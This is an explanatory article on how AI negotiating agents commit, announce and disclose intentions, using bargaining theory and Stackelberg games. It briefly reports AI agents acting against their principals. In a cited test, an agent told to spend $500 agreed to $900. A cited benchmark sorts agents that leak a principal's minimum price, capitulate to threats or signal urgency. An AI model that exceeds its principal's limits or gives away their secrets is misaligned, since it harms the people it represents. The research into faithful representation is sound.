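# Commitment and disclosure of intentions by AI negotiating agents

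## What a negotiating agent can bind, say and reveal

A negotiating agent bargains over terms on behalf of someone else, its principal. Lawyers, estate agents and union officials have long done this work. An AI negotiating agent is software, today usually built on a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text). It takes instructions from a person or firm, exchanges offers with a human or another such program, and sometimes has the authority to close the deal itself. How well it does depends partly on its skill at haggling, but also on which of its future choices it gives up and how much of what it knows it reveals to the other side, both of which economists have studied since the 1950s.

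### A sale between 60 and 100

Suppose a seller would accept no less than 60 dollars for a camera, and a buyer would pay up to 100. Each has an AI agent to negotiate for them. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. A reservation price usually reflects what a party can get elsewhere. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment in which language models haggle over goods, each agent's instructions include a reservation price and an assurance that the agent can always trade with the market at that price if the bargaining fails.

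At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so their combined gain is 40 whatever the price. This total is the joint surplus, which is what the parties gain together compared with no deal. The price only determines how they divide it. If the agents fail to agree, neither party gains anything. This outcome is called an impasse because a deal would have benefited both parties.

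Moving from an impasse to a sale at 75 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Raising the price from 75 to 85 is not, because the buyer pays the extra 10 that the seller gains. When price is the only term, no deal in the range is a Pareto improvement on any other, but adding terms can make such improvements possible. If the seller would pay 12 to keep the camera for another week, and the wait costs the buyer only 2, then late delivery adds 10 to the joint surplus, and a small price cut can leave both better off. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called the search for such adjustments the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining and distinguished it from the "distributional" aspect, in which more for one side means less for the other.

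Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the answer still used as the benchmark for where between 60 and 100 the price should fall. He assumed two highly rational bargainers, equal in skill, who each know the other's preferences fully, and he set three conditions for a reasonable solution. First, there should be no other available deal that both would prefer. Second, if the two positions are symmetrical, the solution should treat the parties alike. Third, if they would choose a certain deal from a wide set of possibilities, removing some of the others should not change their choice. Nash proved that these conditions pick out the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, each measured from the no-deal outcome. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, later showed that an axiom of individual rationality (roughly, that agreeing beats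 not agreeing) can replace the first condition without changing the result.

For the camera, the product is (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*). It peaks at a price of 80, where each side gains 20 and the product is 400; at 70 it is 10 × 30 = 300. The Nash bargaining solution of this sale is therefore 80. The gains are equal because both sides measure them in money and value money in roughly the same way. Without money, the solution can give unequal gains. In Nash's own example, two people barter a book, a bat, a pen, a knife and other small things, and by his figures one gains 12 and the other 5.

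The price of 80 is more a benchmark than a forecast, because real negotiators differ in skill and each normally hides its reservation price from the other. Even if they hid nothing, game theory's standard tool, the Nash equilibrium, would not single out one price. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution concept.

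Suppose the two agents name prices at the same time, and the item sells at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both name 80, a seller who asks for 81 instead loses the sale, and one who asks for 79 gets less money. The buyer can't gain by changing its price either. The same is true if both name 65, or both name 95. It is even true if the seller asks for 100 and the buyer offers 60. No sale takes place, but neither can gain by giving way alone.

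Schelling argued that bargaining has "no resting place" because, at any price in the range, at least one party would have been willing to retreat further, and the other knows it. He explained the outcome by the parties' tactics, above all the deliberate and irreversible surrender of one's own freedom to choose.

### Binding oneself, announcing, disclosing

The buyer's agent might tell the seller "my software cannot pay more than 70", "I will not pay more than 70", or "my limit is 100". These messages differ in what the seller can believe and in what the agent can still do afterwards.

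If the software really cannot pay more than 70, the buyer has made a commitment, which is a restriction on its own later choices that it cannot undo, or can undo only by taking a loss. The seller must now accept 70 or make no sale, and selling at 70 gives it a gain of 10. So it sells, and the buyer gains 30 instead of the 20 it would have gained from an even split. Even if the seller knows that the camera is worth 100 to the buyer, it cannot get a higher price, because the buyer can no longer pay one.

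In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather lose the house, and a seller who sees the bet can work this out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of device "soft" because it changes the buyer's incentives but leaves his options in place. A "hard" device, such as a spending cap in the software, removes options. Both kinds give the buyer an advantage by reducing its flexibility. If the seller needs 72, a buyer with a hard cap of 70 loses the deal even when it would have been worthwhile. If the seller cannot see the restriction, the buyer loses flexibility without gaining the advantage.

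"I will not pay more than 70" is an announcement, a public statement of intent that does not bind the speaker. Suppose the seller replies that it will not accept less than 85. The buyer's agent can hold out and get nothing, or pay 85 and gain 15, and the seller can work this out too. Economists use the term cheap talk for communication that costs nothing, binds no one and cannot be checked by the listener. Listeners have little reason to believe it when one side's gain is the other's loss. The announcement need not be a lie, though. Schelling wondered about a buyer who feels firmly resolved not to budge but may not know what he would do if the tactic failed.

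Announcements work better when the agents' interests align. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, one agent announces an intention to speak with a client, which lets the other work on the firm's accounts. Neither has any reason to mislead the other about its plans.

When a buyer's agent says "My limit is 100", it makes a disclosure. It reveals private information, here its reservation price, without making any claim about what it will do. The agent keeps every option it had, including offering 65 or walking out. But it cannot take the information back, and a seller who was ready to settle at 80 may now hold out for 95.

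Whether the seller should believe a disclosure depends on who would profit if it were false. A buyer seldom has reason to exaggerate its limit, so a claim of 100 is fairly credible without evidence. A claim of 65 is less credible, because a buyer with a limit of 100 would like to make it too. Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A person can prove an income by opening books that a reputable firm has audited, but someone lying about their income has no such books to show. A disclosure is verifiable when the counterpart can check the evidence, so that the claim cannot be false.

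A seller cannot tell from the wording alone which of these acts it is dealing with. An agent with no spending cap can write "my software cannot pay more than 70", which is then a false statement about the software. Schelling imagined a society in which only some people treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When one of them says "$16,000, cross my heart", the offer is final, whereas everybody knows that anyone else who names a figure is only bargaining. Reputation can also make a statement binding, since a buyer who would suffer an intolerable loss of prestige by exceeding his declared limit can commit himself simply by declaring it loudly enough.

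The distinction between disclosure and commitment also matters for repairing failed negotiations. Dafoe and colleagues cite an argument from social science that rational parties fail to cooperate only if they lack information or cannot make credible threats and promises. Disclosure can supply missing information, but it cannot make a promise credible if the party making it will have no reason to keep it.

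### What changes when the agent is software

Schelling already saw that using an agent can strengthen a principal's commitment. Suppose a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the agent's lack of authority to pay more helps the board. The principal can also pick an agent whose incentives differ from its own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

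A principal who hires a human must largely accept the incentives that person already has. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that a principal can in theory choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly, for instance by making it less desperate to reach agreement. They add that if every principal does this, the result may be a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

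Software also offers new ways to make an agent's intentions visible. A counterpart with access to a program's file can read its instructions, whereas a human agent may keep his in his head or in a letter that he need not show. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models that write their strategies as code that the other models can read. People and programs can inspect and test such code and sometimes formally verify it, which they cannot do with the opaque numerical weights of a neural network. A counterpart can also run a copy of the program to find out what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) examines how games change when one player can do this at a cost, and whether the ability builds trust or sometimes backfires.

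There are obstacles to both simulating an agent and reading its code. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines agents that use randomness the simulator cannot predict, so a test run may not match the real one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the idea of agents reading one another's code had not yet found practical applications. In an agent built on a language model, the part that can make credible commitments is probably a short program around the model, such as one that enforces a price cap, rather than the model itself.

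Signatures and logs are closer to practical use. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, records a user's constraints in mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital objects that make any tampering detectable. The mandate with the budget goes to the payment side: the credential provider, the payment networks and the merchant's payment processor. The merchant receives a separate mandate covering the items and terms of purchase. The linked mandates form an audit trail of who authorised what. In a negotiation, it matters a great deal who can see the budget. If the seller can see it, a signed and unalterable cap of 70 works as a commitment, while a signed cap of 100 reveals the buyer's reservation price.

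A limit that exists only as an instruction to a language model is much weaker. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a simulated iPhone purchase in which the buyer hoped to spend $500. The agent haggled a little over the usual $1,000 price and agreed to $900. That test used models from mid-2025 or earlier, but the point about design does not depend on the model's quality. The claim "my software cannot pay more than 70" becomes true when something outside the conversation, such as the payment system, blocks any payment above 70.

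The agent also holds its principal's secrets while talking to the party that would profit from them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) classifies the resulting failures, using the sale of a used car as an example. An agent may leak, answering "$12,000" when asked for the seller's minimum. It may capitulate, accepting $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave. Or it may signal that its principal is in a hurry without stating any fact. In the terms used here, leaks and signals are disclosures that the principal never authorised, while capitulation shows that a stated position was an announcement with no commitment behind it. These failures may not show in the result. A seller's agent that reveals its minimum of 60 and then sells at 62 has still closed a profitable sale, so *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for users, does not treat an agreement as proof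 of faithful representation. The law imposes duties of confidence and honesty on those who act for others.

AI agents already negotiate over real money. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate binding terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites a claim by the vendor Pactum that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without human sign-off.

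Any mechanism that binds an agent, or has it announce or reveal something, can be judged by whether it helps the party that uses it and whether it raises the joint surplus, and the two answers can differ. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100 and the seller's limit is certain to be 60. A buyer that commits to 70 gains 10 more than it would from an even split, while the joint surplus stays at 40. If the seller's limit is equally likely to be 60 or 75, the same commitment earns the buyer 30 half the time, or 15 on average, whereas committing to 76 would earn it 24 for certain. Committing to 70 also lowers the joint surplus, because half the time it prevents a worthwhile sale. Disclosure may benefit the other side more. A buyer's agent that reveals its limit of 100 may end up paying 95, but if a seller with a limit of 60 was about to walk away believing no deal was possible, the disclosure saves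 a surplus of 40, of which the buyer keeps 5.

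## Committing first: the Stackelberg model

In a Stackelberg game, one party (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) sees the commitment before acting. The follower then makes its best response, which is whatever earns it most given what the leader has fixed. For example, a buyer is the leader if its software caps its offers at 70 dollars and the seller sees the cap before deciding whether to sell. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this order of play in 1934, for markets in which one firm fixes its plans before its rival does.

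The model assumes that the leader cannot go back on its commitment and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) spells out both of these strong assumptions. Commitments that the follower cannot see clearly, or doubts, need separate treatment. The leader must also know what the follower wants in order to predict its response.

### A buyer, a supplier and a depot

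Conitzer uses a small abstract game to show the advantage of leading. Its payoffs also fit a purchasing agreement. A buyer chooses between small orders (U, for "up") and large ones (D, for "down"). A supplier carries on as before (L, for "left") or opens a depot near the buyer (R, for "right"). Small orders save the buyer 1 in storage, and a nearby depot is worth 2 to it. The supplier earns 1 if it opens a depot and the orders are large, or if it doesn't and the orders are small. Otherwise it earns nothing. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

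| | L: no depot | R: depot |
|---|---|---|
| U: small orders | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D: large orders | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the buyer and supplier choose at the same time, small orders are better for the buyer whatever the supplier does. They bring the buyer 1 instead of 0 without a depot, and 3 instead of 2 with one. The supplier can work this out, so it opens no depot and each side gains 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Large orders and a depot would give the buyer 2 and still give the supplier 1, but the supplier can't count on large orders because the buyer would switch to small ones once the depot opened. For the same reason, the buyer gains nothing by saying that it will place large orders.

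Now suppose the buyer first signs a contract with a high minimum quantity. The supplier then earns 1 with a depot and 0 without, so it opens one. The buyer gets 2, the supplier still gets 1, and the joint surplus rises from 2 to 3. The commitment is a Pareto improvement, and the buyer achieves it by giving up the option it would always have preferred to use.

### Committing to odds

The buyer can do better still by leaving the order size partly to chance. This is a mixed commitment, in which the leader fixes the probabilities of several actions instead of committing to a single one, as in a pure commitment. Suppose the buyer's ordering software will draw the order size at random after the supplier has decided, with a 51% chance of large orders, and nobody can alter the program. The supplier now earns an average of 0.51 if it opens the depot and 0.49 if it doesn't, so it opens the depot. The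 buyer gets 3 with probability 0.49 and 2 with probability 0.51, an average of 2.49.

More generally, let *q* be the probability of large orders. The supplier earns *q* with a depot and 1 − *q* without one, so it opens the depot if *q* is above one half. With the depot open, the buyer averages 3 − *q*, so it wants *q* as low as the supplier will accept. That is one half, where the buyer gets 2.5 and the supplier 0.5.

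Their combined gain is still 3. As long as the supplier opens the depot, *q* only affects how they split it, much as the price divided the 40 dollars in the camera sale. Compared with no commitment, the even mixture raises the combined gain from 2 to 3 but lowers the supplier's own gain from 1 to 0.5.

When the chance of large orders is exactly one half, the supplier earns the same with or without the depot. If it decides against the depot, the buyer's average drops from 2.5 to 0.5. In a "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, and in a "weak" one it breaks them against the leader (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019, *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*). Most work on computing commitments assumes a strong equilibrium. Without that assumption the buyer would have no best commitment, since it could get ever closer to 2.5 (with a 50.1% chance of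 large orders, then 50.01%) but never reach it. In practice the difference is tiny. A camera buyer facing a seller with a limit of 60 can solve the same problem by capping its offers at 60.01.

The buyer must commit to the odds before the supplier learns the result of the draw. If it tosses a coin first and commits to whatever comes up, the supplier sees that commitment. The buyer then gets 2 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get by committing to large orders. Conitzer points out that drawing first doesn't help in any game, because an average over pure commitments cannot exceed the best of them.

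### Computing the best commitment

Solving a game with two actions per side takes only a little algebra, but a supply contract may offer the leader dozens of options. Trying every mixture in steps of one percentage point soon becomes impractical, because ten actions already allow more than four trillion mixtures. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006, which Conitzer also describes in his later article. For each of the follower's actions, the method finds the leader's best mixture among those to which that action is a best response. The leader then picks the best of these mixtures.

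Each step is a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve even large ones quickly. Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of the leader's action *s*, *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the payoffs of leader and follower, and *t*\* for the follower action under examination. The programme is:

Maximise Σₛ *u*₁(*s*, *t*\*) *p*(*s*), subject to

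- Σₛ [*u*₂(*s*, *t*\*) − *u*₂(*s*, *t*)] *p*(*s*) ≥ 0 for every follower action *t*;
- Σₛ *p*(*s*) = 1;
- *p*(*s*) ≥ 0 for every leader action *s*.

The sum to maximise is the leader's average payoff if the follower responds with *t*\*. The first constraint ensures that the follower responds this way, by requiring that no other action *t* would earn it more on average. The other two constraints make the *p*(*s*) a probability distribution.

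The depot game has two programmes to solve. For R, the buyer maximises 3*p*(U) + 2*p*(D) subject to *p*(D) − *p*(U) ≥ 0, and the solution is one half each, worth 2.5. For L, it maximises *p*(U) subject to *p*(U) − *p*(D) ≥ 0, and the solution is small orders for certain, worth 1. So the buyer chooses the even mixture. If the follower had a third action that was never a best response, no probabilities would satisfy the constraints of its programme, and the leader could ignore it.

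Each follower action requires one programme, and the time to solve each programme grows only moderately with the size of the game. No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of the same game quickly in every case, and computer scientists have strong reasons to doubt that one exists. Computing what to commit to can therefore be easier for software than computing how to play without commitment.

That advantage depends on knowing *u*₂, which negotiators usually hide. In *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, Letchford (2013) studied leaders who know only the follower's possible types and the payoffs and probability of each. He proved that finding the best commitment is then NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. He also proved that in many versions even a good approximation is hard to compute. The camera buyer who was unsure of the seller's limit faced a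 very small version of this problem.

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the model by letting the leader also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. For example, a buyer could promise a bonus to a supplier with a depot for any month in which the buyer places a small order.

### Moving first in plain view

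In some games a leader who fixes a single action is sure to lose. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin showing heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and loses a dollar to the second if they differ. A first player who commits to either heads or tails will lose every time, because the second player will choose the opposite.

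When neither player commits, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each breaks even on average. The first player can commit to those odds without doing any worse. Heads and tails each win half the time against an even mixture, so knowing the odds doesn't help the second player. Knowing the result of the draw would help, but the commitment doesn't reveal it. The first player does worse by committing to any other odds. If it commits to heads with probability 0.6, for example, the second player will always choose tails, and the first will lose an average of 20 cents a round.

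Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that in every two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed commitment earns the leader exactly what it would get in equilibrium. Conitzer illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, noting as the one exception that a player does better by not playing each move equally often against an opponent who always plays scissors, whatever anyone commits to.

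Negotiated deals contain similar situations, especially where one side checks on the other. Suppose a supplier who pads an invoice gains 10 if the buyer's agent doesn't audit it and loses 40 if the agent does. If the agent commits to auditing each invoice with probability *q*, padding brings the supplier 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* on average, which is negative when *q* exceeds 0.2. So a commitment to audit slightly more than a fifth of invoices, chosen at random, deters all padding. Publishing a list of the invoices due for audit would deter padding only on those. A supplier who can predict the software's random numbers could work out that list from the published odds.

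Security agencies have used mixed commitments because attackers can watch patrols before they strike. Letchford describes a system that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, and one that the US Coast Guard introduced in 2011 for patrols in the port of Boston. Conitzer reports that, under a mild assumption about how guards can be deployed, the defender's best mixed commitment in such games is also an equilibrium strategy of the game without commitment. A defender can therefore use it without knowing whether anyone is watching.

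### When committing cannot hurt

Outside zero-sum games, the best mixed commitment can bring the leader more than equilibrium play, as it does in the depot game. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) works out in full the conditions under which it never brings less, for games between two players with finitely many actions, where the leader may commit to any mixture of its actions and the follower always chooses a best response.

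The leader can commit to its own strategy from the Nash equilibrium it likes best. Every action the follower used in that equilibrium is then still a best response, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. Another commitment may earn it more.

If the follower breaks ties the other way, the leader can usually adjust the odds a little, as the buyer did by moving from 50% to 51%. This always works in generic games, whose payoffs contain no exact coincidences. The working paper *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) states that the leader's payoff in these games is a single number. The adjustment fails when, for example, the follower earns exactly the same from two actions whatever the leader does. The leader's payoff may then lie anywhere in an interval, but that interval is at least as good for the leader as the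 corresponding set of Nash payoffs.

The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, found an easy proof by merging the separate linear programmes into one. In the merged programme, the leader acts as the mediator. It draws both actions, plays its own, and recommends the other to the follower, under the constraint that the follower wants to obey. The leader's best correlated equilibrium solves the same programme with added constraints that ensure the leader wants to obey too. Adding constraints cannot raise a maximum, so a leader that can commit does at least as well as in its best correlated equilibrium.

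These results don't show that committing never hurts. They assume that the leader picks the best commitment, which it may fail to do if it misjudges the follower's payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, so they don't carry over to a buyer who commits in front of several competing suppliers. And because the comparison is with simultaneous play, a leader can get more than its equilibrium payoff in that game but less than it would have got if the other side had gone first.

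*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that when a leader's best commitment is to a single action, that commitment and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium, so the leader gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. The result holds in non-degenerate games, where the follower has only one best response to each single-action commitment. If the leader did gain by switching to another action after the follower responded, it could have earned more by committing to a mixture with a small chance of that action, too small to change the follower's response. For example, the buyer who commits to always placing large orders would rather order small once the depot is open, so it does better with the 51% commitment, which lets it order small almost half the time.

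The camera sale already has many equilibria when the buyer and seller name their prices simultaneously. A buyer who commits to 61 reaches one of them, and the commitment only rules out the equilibria that the buyer likes less. In the depot game, by contrast, commitment makes possible an outcome that does not occur in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

### How much the leader can gain

In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) introduced three measures of the benefit of committing first: the value of pure commitment, the value of mixed commitment, and the ratio between what mixed and pure commitments can earn. They studied how large each can get in various classes of games, and how large it is on average in random games.

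In the depot game, the buyer gets 1 without commitment, 2 with the best pure commitment and 2.5 with the best mixed one. Pure commitment thus doubles the buyer's payoff, and mixed commitment raises it by a further factor of 1.25. If the depot were worth 100 to the buyer instead of 2, the equilibrium would still be small orders and no depot, which gives the buyer 1, but committing to large orders would give it 100. Raising the depot's value further can make the ratio between these two payoffs as large as one likes, even though each side has only two actions and the equilibrium is obvious.

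The advantage of mixed over pure commitment has no upper limit either. In a version of matching pennies where the winner receives a dollar from a third party and the loser pays nothing, the best pure commitment earns the first player zero, while an even mixture earns 50 cents on average.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) analyses a contest in which two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields, and each receives a share of a battlefield's value in proportion to what it spends there. In the best case, the leader's improvement over the Nash equilibrium is infinite. But at one particular ratio between the two budgets, for which the paper gives a formula, the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide and moving first brings no advantage. These extremes aren't typical of every contest.

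### What happens to the follower

None of these guarantees protects the follower. In the depot game, the follower's payoff stays at 1 if the buyer commits to large orders for certain, but falls to 0.5 if the buyer commits to the even mixture. In matching pennies, however, the follower wins a dollar if the leader makes the mistake of committing to a pure strategy.

Followers can also gain when the leader chooses well. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each sells 4 units, plus one for every dollar its price is below its rival's, or minus one for every dollar it is above. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 dollars and earn 16. If one commits to a price of 6 dollars first, the other's best response is 5. The leader then sells 3 units and earns 18 dollars, while the follower sells 5 units and earns 25. Both earn more than when they set prices at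 the same time, at their customers' expense, but each would rather be the follower.

Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, showed that the follower either earns more than the leader or earns less than it would under simultaneous play. The theorem covers symmetric two-player games with a unique symmetric equilibrium, in which the payoff from a player's best response either always rises or always falls as the other player's choice increases. The follower earns more than the leader in the price game, but earns less than it would under simultaneous play in the standard model of two firms choosing how much to produce.

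In the price game, the follower earns more than the leader because its rival charges a higher price. The leader commits to a price of 6, and the follower undercuts it by charging 5 and earns 25. Against a rival charging 5, the leader could earn at most 20.25, whatever price it chose.

Liu and colleagues found that both sides can also gain in their budget contest, in some instances where the leader's budget exceeds the threshold at which the two equilibria coincide. The depot game isn't symmetric, so von Stengel's theorem doesn't apply to it, and the supplier can end up no better or worse off than before.

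The Stackelberg model takes it as given who leads. In the price game both firms would prefer to wait for the other. Castiglioni and colleagues studied games with several leaders, any of whom may drop out of a joint commitment and become a follower instead, and proved that there is always some joint commitment that none of them wants to leave. In the camera sale both sides would want to lead, because leading lets the buyer push the price down to about 60 or the seller push it up to about 100. The supplier also has a reason to commit first if it expects the buyer to commit to the even mixture. By committing beforehand to opening no depot, it gains 1 instead of 0.5, and the buyer loses 1.5.

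## Making a commitment visible and believable

A buyer's cap of 70 dollars on a camera helps only if the seller knows about it, understands what it rules out and expects it to hold. These conditions can fail independently. The seller may get a garbled report of the cap, mistake it for an opening offer, or suspect that the buyer will soon raise it. The Stackelberg model assumes that none of these problems occurs.

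### When the follower may be misinformed

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) concluded that the first mover's advantage disappears if there is a slight chance that the follower sees the first move incorrectly.

The depot game shows why. The buyer gains 2 if the supplier sees it sign a contract for large orders, and 1 without the contract, but it would gain 3 if it could get the depot while placing small orders. Suppose the supplier learns about the contract from a report that is right 99% of the time. A supplier that is certain the buyer has signed will open the depot even if the report shows no contract, because it will assume the report is wrong. But then the buyer can leave the contract unsigned, place small orders and gain 3. So there is no equilibrium in which the buyer signs for certain. In the only equilibrium without randomising, the buyer places small orders,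 the supplier ignores the report and each gains 1. The same is true even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. In the depot game with a 99% accurate report, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer signs with probability 0.99. The supplier always opens the depot after a positive report and opens it 49% of the time after a negative one. After a negative report, the buyer is equally likely to have signed or not, so the supplier earns the same on average whether or not it opens the depot. The buyer averages 1.99, almost as much as under perfect observation, and the difference shrinks toward zero as errors become rarer.

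Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example, which has the same structure as the depot game. The equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the signal is accurate at least 75% of the time. With a 99% accurate signal, there is a third equilibrium in which the leader hardly ever commits.

Theorists disagree about which of these to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. Schlag analysed the noisy game with a wide variety of evolutionary and learning processes, and found that almost all can end with no first-mover advantage and many always do. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that a game with slight noise generally still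 has an outcome close to at least one that rational players could reach under perfect observation.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a game of this kind with students in Berlin. The first mover hid a choice inside an envelope, and a draw from 100 numbered chips decided whether the label on the outside was true. When one of the chips made the label false, 19 of 20 first movers were choosing the Stackelberg action by the fifth round. When ten chips did, only 7 of 20 chose it in the first round, but 14 did by the fifth. In a separate session of ten rounds, 9 of 11 were choosing it at the end. The second movers mostly treated the label as true. When it showed the Stackelberg action, they responded accordingly in all but 16 of 212 cases.

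Bagwell's result holds only if the follower dismisses a report of the leader's move because it has already deduced what that move must have been. The students didn't reason that way, though software that plays strictly by equilibrium might.

A similar problem arises when the report is accurate but the supplier must pay to get it. A supplier that is sure the buyer has signed has no reason to pay for a check, but a buyer that expects no check has no reason to sign. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking reduces payoffs to what they would be if the follower could see nothing. Here too, the value of commitment returns if the players are less than fully rational. Reading and testing another party's software takes time and computing power, so a buyer that relies on its software to make a commitment visible may benefit from paying for the supplier's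 inspection.

### Learning the odds from past orders

A mixed commitment is harder to observe than a signature because no single order reveals the odds behind it. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who sees only a limited number of the leader's past draws and responds to their frequencies. The follower assumes the leader's odds are fixed, so Bagwell's problem doesn't arise.

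Suppose the buyer in the depot game commits to ordering large exactly half the time, which is worth 2.5 to it if the supplier knows the odds. But the supplier sees only the last 11 orders, and opens a depot if most of them were large. Half the time, most of them will be small, so the buyer averages 1.5 overall, less than the 2 it would get by always ordering large. A list of 101 orders doesn't help, since a majority of small orders is just as likely.

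The buyer can remedy this by moving away from the edge. If it places large orders 75% of the time, a list of 11 orders will show a majority of large ones about 97% of the time, and the buyer averages 2.18. With a list of 101, it can go down to 60% and average about 2.36. Muthukumar and Sahai give a general method for finding such robust commitments, and prove that the leader's payoff approaches the Stackelberg payoff as observations accumulate. The gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. They also show that with many observations, a leader can gain little from the follower's sampling errors, because no commitment earns much more than the Stackelberg payoff.

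In simulations of randomly generated security games with five targets, the ordinary Stackelberg commitment did far worse on average than the robust one, even after a very large number of observations. Two kinds of commitment don't need to be made robust. One is a commitment in a zero-sum game, where a follower who misjudges the odds can only help the leader. The other is a pure commitment, which looks the same in every sample. For example, if a buyer always places large orders, its record will show only large orders.

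### Sending an agent with other aims

The board of directors in Schelling's example bound itself by sending an agent with no authority to pay more. A principal can also bind itself by giving its agent a goal that differs from its own. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed this in 1987 for firms whose owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales.

The two firms that compete on price illustrate the effect. When neither commits, each charges 4 dollars and earns 16. If one owner tells its pricing agent to act as though each unit cost 3 dollars to make instead of nothing, and the rival knows this, the agent charges more, the rival raises its price too, and the prices settle at 6 and 5 dollars. The outcome is the same as if the first firm had committed to a price of 6 in advance. If both owners choose the best instruction of this kind, each tells its agent to assume a cost of 4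 dollars, and both firms charge 8 and earn 32, at their customers' expense. When firms choose quantities instead of prices, Fershtman and Judd found that owners reward sales to make their managers more aggressive. Output then rises, and both owners earn less than if they had rewarded only profit.

All this depends on the rival knowing the instructions. If it can't see them, they can't influence its price, and the owner does best to tell its agent to pursue real profit. The rival expects this, and both charge 4 again. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined the conditions under which such secret contracts have no commitment value, and added that real contracts typically don't meet those conditions. Terms that an owner includes only to motivate the agent or to share risk may then commit the agent as a side effect. A rival can sometimes guess such terms without seeing them, because most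 owners in the same position would use them.

Visible instructions aren't credible if the owner can change them. Once the rival has set its price at 5, the first owner would prefer to change the instruction and charge 4.50, which earns 20.25 instead of 18. A rival that expects this won't charge 5.

*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* points out that a human agent's contract must give the agent a reason to work and should also strengthen the principal's position against the other side. For example, a camera seller could offer an intermediary no commission on any price below 99 dollars. This is a powerful commitment against a buyer whose limit is 100 dollars, but if the limit turns out to be 90, the intermediary has no reason to sell. An AI agent works without commission, so its owner can choose its instructions purely for their effect on the counterpart.

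### When the owner can rewrite the prompt

A language model takes its instructions from a prompt, which its owner writes and can replace at any time. In the terms of the delegation models, this is a secret contract that one side can renegotiate on its own, and it falls short on each condition for a working commitment.

The counterpart normally sees the agent's messages but not its prompt. Pasting the prompt into the conversation proves little, since anyone can write a fake one. Even a genuine prompt doesn't guarantee what the agent will do, as the simulated iPhone purchase showed. And even if the model follows its prompt exactly, the owner can edit the prompt between two messages or start a second agent with a higher limit. A device that makes the commitment believable therefore has to bind the owner as well as the agent.

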